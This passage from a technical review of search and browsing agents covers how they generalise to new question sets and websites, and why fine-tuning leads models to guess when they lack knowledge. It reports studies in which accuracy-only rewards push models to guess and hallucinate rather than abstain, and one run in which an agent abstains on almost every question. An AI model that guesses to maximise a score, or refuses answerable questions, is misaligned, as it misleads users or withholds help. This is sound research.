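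Answer length is another possible cause. TruthfulQA is a short-form test, so the researchers cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, then removed any incomplete sentence at the end. This left 74 answers (about 3%) empty, which they counted as true but uninformative. Cutting could also turn a true answer into a false one if WebGPT described a belief before calling it a myth. The TriviaQA result suggests that short questions were not a major obstacle in themselves, but in that test a second model extracted the answer from WebGPT's uncut response.

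Finally, people scored WebGPT's answers, whereas GPT-3's scores came from an automatic metric. The metric closely matched human judgement on GPT-3's answers, but WebGPT's answers were out-of-distribution for it. The size of WebGPT's advantage over GPT-3 is therefore uncertain.

An experiment could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What stays the same | Cause under test |
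|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one trained on ELI5 alone and one with some ELI5 questions replaced by misleading ones | Test questions and amount of training data | Distribution shift |
| Neutral and misleading questions on the same topics | Agent and topics | Difficulty of misleading questions |
| Full answers and the same answers cut to 50 tokens | Agent, question and answer | Cutting |
| Human marks for both GPT-3 and WebGPT | Judges and instructions | Scoring method |

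Comparing the two agents tests the developers' hypothesis most directly. The hypothesis would gain support if training on misleading questions made the agent quote bad pages much less often on new topics. If the training made little difference, the shift could not be the main cause. Demonstrators should also answer the misleading questions in WebGPT's browser, to show how well people do with the same search results.

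One could also look at all 64 sampled answers. If they usually included a true one, the policy had found good sources and the reward model had picked the wrong answer. If all 64 were false, the policy had failed before the reward model chose among them.

### New question sets in a familiar browser

Most recent studies of search agents train a model on one or two question sets and test it on those and several others, as Jin and colleagues did with Search-R1. Like Search-R1, *BrowserAgent* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Natural Questions covers general factual questions, and HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions, which require the agent to connect several facts, as in the question about Kepler and the river.

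BrowserAgent controls an ordinary web browser. It can click, type, scroll, switch tabs and go to an address, and it reads each page as a text outline of the page's elements. It browses only an offline copy of Wikipedia from 2022. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 5,300 demonstrations from GPT-4.1. The fine-tuned model then attempted each training question four times. For each question with both right and wrong attempts, the researchers kept the correct attempt with the most reasoning steps. They used these attempts, mixed with some of the original demonstrations, for a second round of fine-tuning.

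The table gives exact-match scores. Yu and colleagues took Search-R1's figures from its developers.

| Question set (exact match, %) | In training data | Starting model with browser | BrowserAgent | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Yes | 14.6 | 38.8 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 13.8 | 45.8 | 37.0 |
| PopQA | No | 24.4 | 43.1 | 39.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | No | 9.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 |
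| MuSiQue | No | 3.9 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Bamboogle | No | 8.0 | 50.4 | 36.8 |

Fine-tuning raised BrowserAgent's score by an average of 28.1 points on the two training sets and 28.4 points on the four new ones. The generalisation gap was 2.7 points before training and 2.4 after. By these measures, fine-tuning helped as much on the new question sets as on the training sets. The starting model also did worst on MuSiQue, so BrowserAgent's low score there is not evidence of a failure to generalise.

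However, the starting model could barely use the browser. It averaged 12.4% over the six sets with the browser, while the same kind of model averaged 14.3% when answering directly without search. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning to operate the browser, and all six tests used the same browser, website and form of answer. The experiment shows that browsing skills learned on Wikipedia carry over to other questions about Wikipedia's contents, but it does not test whether they carry over to another website.

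The gains from training on answers alone carried over much less to new questions. Jin and colleagues' SFT model, which answered without searching, averaged 10.9 points higher than the directly prompted model on the two training sets, but only 0.4 points higher on the four new sets. On PopQA it scored 1.9 points lower. This comparison is as loose as the one for TriviaQA, but the difference makes sense, because the stored answer to one question rarely answers another, while a useful way of searching can work for both.

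BrowserAgent's second round of fine-tuning added 1.7 points on each training set. On the new sets, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points on PopQA to a gain of 4.8 on Bamboogle. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so a gain of 4.8 points is six more correct answers.

The comparison between BrowserAgent and Search-R1 is weak evidence of which training method generalises better. BrowserAgent could take up to 30 steps. When Yu and colleagues limited an earlier version to six steps, its average over samples from the six sets fell from 39.2% to 34.2%, slightly below Search-R1's 34.8%. BrowserAgent also learned from demonstrations by a much stronger model, whereas Search-R1 learned from its own attempts.

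### Training on a single question set

In *CAFE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) started from the same 7-billion-parameter model but found a different pattern. Their agent calls a simple search tool, which the model could already use by following the instructions in its prompt. They treated one question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, as in-domain and tested the agent on six others. The averages below are calculated from their exact-match scores.

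| Stage of training | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Mean of six other sets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 |
| SFT | 63.1 | 37.0 | 26.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 80.6 | 44.5 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then CAFE | 84.0 | 47.3 | 36.7 |

SFT raised the score on the familiar set by 18.3 points but left the average across the six new sets unchanged. Scores rose on HotpotQA, PopQA and Bamboogle and fell on the other three. TriviaQA fell the most, from 56.4% to 52.6%, which is damage as defined earlier. GRPO then raised scores on all six new sets, though the gap between the familiar and new sets kept growing. Every RL run started from the SFT model, so these results don't show what RL would have done alone.

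BrowserAgent gained about equally on old and new sets, but the CAFE model did not. One likely reason is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already search in the CAFE setting, so training improved this general skill less. The training sets also differed, and each team used its own search system and test samples. Search-R1 scores 41.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA in one team's table and 67.0% in the other's, so only comparisons within a table are reliable.

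CAFE lets the agent correct its course during a search by asking for feedback at any step. The same model then acts as a critic, reads the search so far and suggests what to do next. The SFT examples teach this using the starting model's own failures. A stronger model finds the first wrong step, inserts a request for feedback after it, writes the feedback and continues the search. The researchers keep the example if the final answer is correct.

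During RL, CAFE estimates whether asking for feedback was worthwhile. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a question. It asks for feedback in four of them and succeeds in three of those, but succeeds in only one of the other four. The difference in success rates is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With the researchers' settings, CAFE adds half of this difference, 0.25, to the normal reward of 1 or 0 for each attempt in which the agent asked for feedback. It subtracts 0.05 for each further request in the same attempt.

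In this example, GRPO would give every step of the attempts that succeeded after feedback an advantage of 1.09, including the steps that had led the search astray. CAFE lowers the advantage to 0.84 for the steps before the request and raises it to 1.34 for the steps after the feedback. Between rounds of RL, the researchers also train the critic on pairs of comments from two similar searches, one that ended in a correct answer and one that ended in a wrong answer.

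These additions improved scores less than GRPO itself did. On average over the six new sets, CAFE scored 2.8 points higher than SFT followed by GRPO. CAFE also reduced hallucinated answers, which Liu and colleagues defined as those containing a claim that the retrieved evidence did not support. The average hallucination rate on these sets was 28.8% for the starting model, 18.7% after GRPO and 13.0% with CAFE.

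### Questions with no obvious route to the answer

The question sets in these tests are alike in having short answers that an agent can often find in one or a few searches. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) argue in *WebSailor* that training on such questions explains why open agents did so poorly on BrowseComp, a set of hard browsing questions. Leaked answers now complicate the use of BrowseComp.

One paper sorts questions into three levels. The model can answer a level 1 question from memory or with a single search. A level 2 question takes several steps in a clear order, as most multi-hop questions do. A level 3 question gives only vague clues that are connected in complicated ways, and the agent has to work out where to start. The paper places most existing training questions at levels 1 and 2 and BrowseComp at level 3.

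To produce level 3 questions, WebSailor's pipeline starts from an obscure entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and browses the web for related entities. It repeats this from randomly chosen entities until it has a dense network of facts. It then selects part of the network, writes a question about it and makes the details vaguer. For example, an exact date might become "in the early 2010s", and a founder's name might be reduced to an initial.

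Li and colleagues compared these questions with the training set of WebDancer, an earlier open agent. More than half of WebDancer's recorded solutions used only two tool calls, and almost none used more than ten. WebSailor's solutions often used more than five and sometimes more than twenty. OpenAI's o4-mini, with browsing tools, answered 90.2% of WebDancer's training questions, 47.3% of WebSailor's and 26.3% of BrowseComp's. Some of the difficulty is artificial, because several answers can satisfy the conditions of a blurred question.

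The agents trained on the harder questions did better on BrowseComp. WebSailor scored 6.7% with 7 billion parameters and 12.0% with 72 billion, compared with 2.5% for the 32-billion-parameter WebDancer. OpenAI's Deep Research, a closed product, scored 51.5%. These scores date from mid-2025 and do not cover the closed agents of late 2026.

The result is consistent with the claim about easy training questions, but WebSailor also rewrote the reasoning in its demonstrations and changed the RL procedure, so the harder questions may account for only part of the improvement. A controlled test would train one agent on easy questions and another on hard ones, using the same procedure and number of examples. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found weaker generalisation from hard questions to easy ones, but WebSailor, trained only on hard questions, outscored the other agents on 200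 simple factual questions. All of these agents could search, which may make simple questions easy regardless of the training data.

Harder questions also cause a problem for RL, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Li and colleagues therefore used SFT on just over 2,000 successful solutions before starting RL. A 32-billion-parameter model that skipped SFT improved with RL but finished well behind one that had SFT first, with the largest gap on BrowseComp.

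An agent trained on easier questions may gain little on hard ones, as CAFE's results on BrowseComp-Plus show. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so the web and search engine can't change between tests. People have verified some of the documents as evidence for the answers, while others look relevant but don't help. The starting model matched the stored answer on 4.4% of questions. The score was 5.3% after SFT, 6.8% after SFT and GRPO, and 7.7% with CAFE.

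Each stage helped a little on questions unlike those in training, but the total gain was 3.3 points, compared with 39.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 10.3 on average over the six other sets. The questions were already very hard for the model, which scored 4.4% before any fine-tuning, so their unfamiliarity relative to the fine-tuning data cannot be the only reason for the low final score.

One of the solved questions asks for a short trail with a structure from the 1800s, given the trail's width, its elevation gain and its distances from an airport in Colorado and one in Chicago. The agent searched for airport distances and found a page that mentioned Grand Junction, Colorado, but at first failed to use this location. It asked for feedback, and the critic told it to combine the Colorado location with the trail's features. The next search found the correct answer, the Old Kiln Trail. In its final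 reasoning, the agent checked the length, width, elevation gain and old kiln, but not the airport distances. The developers chose this case to illustrate a recovery, so it doesn't show how often feedback helps on such questions.

### Websites absent from the training data

An agent can also encounter a website that it has never used. Mind2Web, a dataset that Deng and colleagues released in 2023, separates this from other kinds of novelty by dividing its test tasks into three parts: new tasks on websites that appear in the training data; tasks on new websites in domains that appear there, such as travel; and tasks in entirely new domains. If an agent does well on the first part and badly on the second, the new websites are the likely cause. However, the parts contain different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to task difficulty. Ishmam and Marino avoided this problem by keeping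 the tasks the same and changing only the design of the pages.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, distinguish two ways an agent can fail on a new site and design a separate remedy for each. In a syntactic mismatch, the agent misreads the page's format. On an unfamiliar travel site, it might try to click a button called "Search" when the button is called "Go". In a semantic mismatch, the agent misjudges what an action will do. It might click "Go" expecting a list of flights, but the site opens a window that asks for a date.

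Their remedy for misread formats adjusts the model slightly while it works. Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a set of internal numbers $H$ and multiplies them by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible token. The method adds a small vector $\delta$:

$$\text{scores} = (H+\delta)\,W^{\top}.$$

At each step the program changes $\delta$ so that the model predicts the text of its current input a little better. If that text contains "Go", the model becomes more likely to output "Go". The rest of the network stays the same, and $\delta$ returns to zero at the start of each task.

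To address misjudged actions, an agent explores the site before it receives any user's task. A language model invents ten personas, each with something to try, such as a first-time visitor who searches for a flight without choosing a date. The agent tries these ideas, and a model writes down what each action did. OpenAI's o3 removes trivial and repeated notes, and the rest go into the agent's prompt for real tasks.

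Chen and colleagues tested both methods on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of websites that researchers host themselves. The vector raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, from 17% to 18%, and exploration raised it to 20%. Exploration took GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, from 12% to 18%. An earlier method, which trains a separate model to predict the next page, took it only to 13.5%. The larger GPT-4.1 shows how much the effect of exploration varies by site:

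| WebArena site | Tasks | GPT-4.1 (%) | With exploration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 187 | 37 | 33 |
| Shopping administration | 182 | 31 | 27 |
| GitLab | 180 | 48 | 45 |
| Map | 109 | 28 | 31 |
| Reddit | 106 | 29 | 42 |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2 | 23 |

The study's most prominent result, the rise from 2% to 23%, comes from 48 tasks and amounts to about ten more successes. On the three sites with the most tasks, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with exploration. Chen and colleagues suggest that simple sites work as the model already predicts, so the notes add little and make the prompt longer.

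They report that GPT-4.1 improved overall from 30% to 35%. Weighting the site scores by the number of tasks gives 33.8% before and 34.6% after, an improvement of less than one percentage point. The same calculation reproduces their averages for GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the benefit of exploration looks more certain for these two smaller models than for GPT-4.1.

Exploration helped Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct more than the vector did, but this is only weak evidence that misjudged actions cause more failures than misread formats. The remedies differ in strength, since the vector changes the model very little. The notes from exploration can also help with the format, because a note about what "Go" does includes the button's name. A more direct test would count the two kinds of error in the agents' logs, or change only the labels on a page in one condition and only the effects of its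 buttons in another.

The sites may not have been new to these models either. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch with pretraining, but they did not fine-tune the models on other websites first, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4.1's training data covered WebArena. A model may also have learned the usual designs of GitLab and Reddit well, since both sites are widely used.

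Exploration helped even without a stronger model. GPT-4o mini reached 19% when it explored the sites and wrote the notes itself, and 18% with GPT-4.1's notes. Exploration used the most tokens, about 7 million per site, but the agent can use the resulting notes for all later tasks there. WebArena's sites stay the same between exploration and testing. On a live site, a redesign could make the notes wrong, and the agent would have to explore again.

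## Why fine-tuned models guess when they lack the knowledge

WebGPT nearly always attempted an answer on TruthfulQA, although a quarter of its answers there were false. Kang and colleagues propose an explanation for this kind of guessing. When fine-tuning questions ask for facts the model lacks, it still learns some way of responding to them, and it responds the same way when a user later asks for another fact it lacks. If they are right, developers can change this default response by changing the answers or rewards for those fine-tuning questions.

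### The hypothesis

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on questions of the form "Where did X die?", each with the correct city. Pretraining has already linked Kepler's name to Regensburg, so the model needs only a small adjustment to produce that answer. The model has no such link for an obscure parish organist. To answer correctly, it would have to memorise the city from the fine-tuning example alone, which is harder.

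The organist still counts towards the training loss, and the model can lower that loss without learning anything about him. If 30% of the obscure people in the training set died in Vienna, the model does better on average by giving Vienna a probability of 30% whenever it doesn't recognise the name. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i).$$

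Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ contains the fine-tuning examples that require knowledge the pretrained model lacks. The training signal $s_i$ for query $x_i$ is a target answer in SFT and a reward function in RL. The sum uses the same distribution $P$ for every example, regardless of the query.

The SFT loss is lowest when $P$ gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. If half of those examples have the answer B and half have C, giving B and C a probability of 0.5 each results in an average loss of 0.69, while giving A, B, C and D a probability of 0.25 each results in a loss of 1.39.

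Kang and colleagues hypothesise that the model moves towards $P_{\text{unf}}$ as a new query becomes less familiar. This requires the network to have some signal that it lacks the relevant link, since otherwise it would guess about Kepler too. They cite earlier findings that models' internal representations reflect some uncertainty. Other research had found a similar default in networks without pretraining, but that default reflected the whole training set.

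### Changing the labels on unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by changing the training signal for unfamiliar examples and keeping the rest of the training the same. One set of experiments used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They showed the pretrained model a few solved questions and recorded the negative log probability it gave the correct letter. A training question counted as unfamiliar if this value exceeded 0.36, meaning a probability below about 70%. The unfamiliar half of the training set therefore included questions the model could partly answer.

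In one version of the training set, the target answers were spread evenly over A to D. The other version kept that even spread for familiar questions, but half the target answers to unfamiliar questions were B and half were C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over the four letters. The second model's probabilities approached half B and half C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

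For TriviaQA, a training question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of the pretrained model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers trained three models with different labels:

| Labels in the TriviaQA training set | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
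| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | No change in how often it said "I don't know" |

The random placement controls for how often "I don't know" appears in the training data. If frequency alone explained the refusals, the second and third models would have behaved alike. They differed because only the second was trained on examples that paired the phrase with questions it couldn't answer. A developer who adds refusals without checking which questions the model can answer may therefore get a model that declines easy questions and guesses at hard ones.

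### Guessing under different rewards

In RL, the default depends on which response earns the highest average reward on the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If $p$ is the chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is

$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3.$$

A random guess among four letters has $p=0.25$ and an expected reward of −1.75. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining in the experiment where the reward for abstaining was −3, but worse in the one where it was 0.

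| Chance of being right | Expected reward for answering | Better choice if abstaining earns −3 | Better choice if abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | No difference | Abstain |
| 25% | −1.75 | Answer | Abstain |
| 60% | 0 | Answer | No difference |
| 80% | +1 | Answer | Answer |

As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more often if abstaining lost 3 points and abstained more often if it carried no penalty. This happened on both MMLU, where a fifth option stood for abstention, and TriviaQA. When abstaining carries no penalty, guessing breaks even at a 60% chance of being right, but the experiments don't show that the models switched at exactly that point.

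Before RL, SFT had taught the MMLU models to choose the abstention option half the time and the TriviaQA models to say "I don't know" 40% of the time. RL can only reinforce responses that a model sometimes produces, so a model that almost never abstains might not learn to do so from the same rewards.

### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar answers

A reward model can lack knowledge too. If it has to judge a claim about the parish organist's death and knows nothing about him, it can lower its training loss by predicting the average score of the unfamiliar claims it was trained on. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Half of the familiar training examples were correct and half were wrong. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test answers approached 1, even for wrong ones.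 When all the unfamiliar training examples were wrong, the predictions approached 0.

The direction of the reward model's error matters if developers then use the model for RL. For example, if the reward is +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, a biography with four true claims earns 8 points, and adding an invented claim should reduce this to 5. If the reward model scores the invented claim as true, the biography earns 10 points, so RL makes such inventions more likely. If it scores a true claim as false, RL trains the policy to omit that claim, which makes the biography less informative but adds no falsehoods.

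To avoid overestimates, Kang and colleagues trained a "conservative" reward model. They sampled answers from Llama 2 7B, the pretrained model they would turn into the reward model, and labeled the claims with an automatic fact-checker called FActScore. Llama tended to write falsehoods where it lacked knowledge, so most of the claims that the reward model couldn't assess had low scores. They trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts. Those answers could include true facts that Llama hadn't learned, which taught the standard model to give high scores to unfamiliar claims.

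The researchers used each reward model to train a policy with PPO, on prompts for short biographies or the premises of books and films. The table gives the average share of true facts in the policies' answers.

| Task | SFT only | RL with standard reward model | RL with conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two RL policies produced about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from writing less. When asked about *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named a town in Maine and the two sisters, but got some details wrong. The policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

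The conservative reward model may have been more accurate partly because it was trained on Llama's own writing, which resembles the text it later had to score, while the standard one was trained on GPT-3.5's. This leaves some doubt about how much the low scores on unfamiliar claims contributed. Training both reward models on Llama's answers, with the false unfamiliar claims removed from one training set, could separate the two effects. Any systematic errors in FActScore would also have affected both the training labels and the final results, since it was used to produce both.

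### Fine-tuning on new facts

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on held-out queries in the same style as the training queries, and note that the hypothesis describes entirely unfamiliar queries better than partly familiar ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied a related problem in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using a different model, Google's PaLM 2-S. They varied the share of new facts in the fine-tuning data and measured how well the model could still answer questions about facts it had learned in pretraining.

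They tested each fact with ten different prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. During fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, which supports Kang and colleagues' premise that unfamiliar examples are harder to fit. Accuracy on the development set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point.

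Longer training did much more harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorised every training answer but made more mistakes about previously known facts. When a model was fine-tuned only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions about well-known facts fell from 95.6% at its best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. With well-known training facts, it fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear regression:

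$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the training set is unknown, going from $u=0$ to $u=0.5$ lowers the predicted accuracy by 4.2 points. On questions about seven relations that did not appear in the training data, the coefficients were smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0. Learning new answers to "Where is X located?" could thus increase errors on "Who founded Y?"

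These results only partly fit the hypothesis. It expects blind guesses from a model that hasn't memorised the unfamiliar answers, but PaLM 2-S did memorise them with enough training. The model also got worse at answering questions about facts it knew, which the hypothesis predicts it would answer correctly. Kang and colleagues trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This may have limited both memorisation and damage in their experiments.

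Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", as in one of Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA runs. The model then answered 58.7% of test questions, with 61.8% accuracy on those, while the ordinary fine-tuned model answered every question with 43.0% accuracy. This is evidence from a second model that relabelling changes the default response. The model trained on relabelled data gave fewer wrong answers, but it also answered only 36.3% of all the questions correctly (61.8% of 58.7%), about 7 percentage points less than the ordinary model.

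### Ignoring the name in the question

$P_{\text{unf}}$ can't be independent of the input when a training set mixes different kinds of question. If it were, the model would sometimes answer "When did X die?" with a city. More plausibly, the model uses the form of the question and ignores the name. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found some evidence for this, mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and repeated key experiments with other models of up to 32 billion.

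Researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught a model the facts for 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, and reserved half of the 2,000 for testing. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the other half. In some runs, they replaced all the questions about one attribute, such as the major, with questions about people the model had not learned about. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even though the model had learned the tested facts during pretraining.

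The harm depended on how the new facts were distributed. Even a few examples about majors could do serious harm if all of them were new to the model. Keeping some known majors in the training data reduced the harm. The total number of new facts in a fine-tuning set can therefore understate the risk if those facts are concentrated in one kind of question.

Dang and colleagues also examined attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes when the network computes the next one. Training on unknown people reduced attention to the name in the question, and accuracy fell with it. A model that gives little weight to the name in "What major did … study?" can still produce a plausible major. Adding known examples at the end of training restored attention to names and recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than mixing the same examples in throughout.

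The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts in one reasoning task and tested it on variants. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on variants with the same meaning in different words. This makes it harder to predict how a default learned on one style of fine-tuning question will carry over to queries in a different form.

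Attention to the name is probably only part of the explanation. When the researchers penalised changes in attention during training, errors on a separate set of real-world questions decreased substantially, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further. The most specific prediction of Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is that the model's wrong answers match the distribution of answers in the unfamiliar examples, but the researchers didn't measure this.

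### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Developers could train models to abstain more, but doing so often lowers the scores they publish. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models still guess. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule, an answer with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper graded answers this way.

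"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also argues that there will always be some facts a model could only guess. In a simplified model of pretraining, the error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays is at least roughly the share of those facts that occur only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could still teach the model to abstain on these questions, but a test that gives no credit for abstaining provides no reason to do so.

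Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the test instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Abstaining scores 0, and answering has a positive expected score only when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>t.$$

A 75% threshold requires a penalty of 3 points, and a 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9. The same formula gives the 60% break-even point in Kang and colleagues' second RL experiment, where the penalty for a wrong answer was 1.5 times the reward for a correct one.

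*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the instructions stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model.

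In a test of a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each model answered a question twice, and the system abstained if the model judged the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced the number of both wrong and correct answers for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

The mathematical result shows how a model can maximise its score, but it doesn't show that leaderboards caused a particular model to guess. Benchmarks influence models indirectly, through developers' decisions about data, methods and which version to release. Kang and colleagues' RL runs give more direct evidence, because the scoring rule was the training reward and changing it changed the models' default response.

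### When the model can search

Unlike Kang and colleagues' models, an agent can start looking for nearly any missing fact by typing the words of the question into a search engine. If training rewards this, the hypothesis suggests that searching will become the agent's first response to unfamiliar questions. The default answer then matters mainly when the search fails, so an agent's $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ should contain the training questions that it couldn't answer even with search.

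SFT data often contain no such questions. For example, WebSailor's and CAFE's developers kept only demonstrations that ended in a correct answer. In that case, the hypothesis makes no clear prediction about what the agent will do after a failed search, since the training data have no examples of one. An agent trained by RL does attempt questions on which its searches fail. But if its reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, a wrong guess scores the same as declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues made the same point in 2025, noting that the incentive to guess remains when search fails to produce a confident answer.

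Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, a search agent that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The prompt told both models to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. The test had only 80 questions, so the reported percentages convert to small counts:

| Answers to 80 questions | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
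| Correct | 33 | 41 |
| Wrong | 32 | 36 |
| "I don't know" | 15 | 3 |

RL made the agent more accurate, but the agent also gave four more wrong answers because it rarely abstained. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found a similar effect in mathematics, reporting in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard RL could reduce refusals on unanswerable problems by more than 80%.

### Rewarding a search agent for abstaining

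The obvious remedy is to reward "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Separating abstentions from wrong answers matters most in groups of attempts with no correct answer. If both earn −1, every attempt in such a group gets the same reward, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO. With the three-way reward, the abstentions get a positive advantage and the wrong answers a negative one.

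Rewarding abstention can also teach a model to abstain on almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. With an abstention reward of only 0.05 and no SFT before RL, the agent abstained on 99.9% of test questions and answered none correctly. The same training without the abstention reward produced an accuracy of 49.3%.

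To maximise expected reward, an agent should abstain for 0.05 points only if its chance of being right is below 5%. GRPO's normalisation is a likely explanation for the collapse. In a group with three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 whether it earns 0.05 or 0.5, the same advantage as the one correct answer in the Kepler example. So even a tiny reward can push the agent strongly towards abstaining early in training, when many groups contain no correct answer. *KARL* (2026) points out that learning stops once all the attempts in a group are alike. The agent may then never discover that it could have answered some of the questions.

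This is a problem for any prediction based on $P_{\text{unf}}$ alone. The formula gives the best fixed response to questions the model can't answer, but the agent also stopped answering questions it could have learned to answer. Its final behaviour depended on where training started. After SFT on 5,000 successful searches, the agent abstained on only 23.9% of questions, even with a much larger abstention reward of 0.2.

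Zhang and colleagues then made the reward for abstaining depend on the question. They estimated $p$, the chance that an agent trained without abstention would answer a training question correctly, and raised any estimate below 0.05 to 0.05. They set the basic reward to $1-p^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma=0.2$, abstaining earns 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it almost never gets right. During training, the method lowers these rewards if the agent abstains more often than expected and raises them if it abstains less often.

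The table gives average results on three sets of multi-hop questions, all after the same SFT. Wrong answers are the remainder after subtracting correct answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Adjusted to the question, $\gamma=0.2$ | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

The adjusted reward led to about as many wrong answers as the fixed one and 4 percentage points more correct answers. One would expect this if abstention has to be tied to the questions that a particular agent can't answer. However, $\gamma=0.2$ was the best of several values the researchers tried, and the comparison covers only one model.

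Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had less predictable results. Shi and colleagues largely restored refusals in mathematics by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same share had no effect on an agent already trained with SFT, which still abstained on only 0.1% of test questions. An agent trained with 30% unanswerable questions and no prior SFT abstained on 52.2%.

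Liu and colleagues also found that a simple bonus for "I don't know" made a smaller agent give up on difficult questions. Their method therefore keeps the bonus mostly off early in training and turns it on fully once accuracy stops improving. The set of questions an agent can't answer shrinks as it learns to search, and *SAAS* (2026) makes a similar point about which questions need a search. So a measurement of what the starting model doesn't know can become outdated during training.

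Researchers could adapt Kang and colleagues' random-label control to search agents. They would train one agent to say "I couldn't find this" on questions where its own searches had failed, and another to say it on the same number of randomly chosen questions. They could then remove the pages containing certain facts from the search index and ask both agents about those facts. If the hypothesis holds for agents, only the first should abstain more often when the pages are missing.

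## Whether imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

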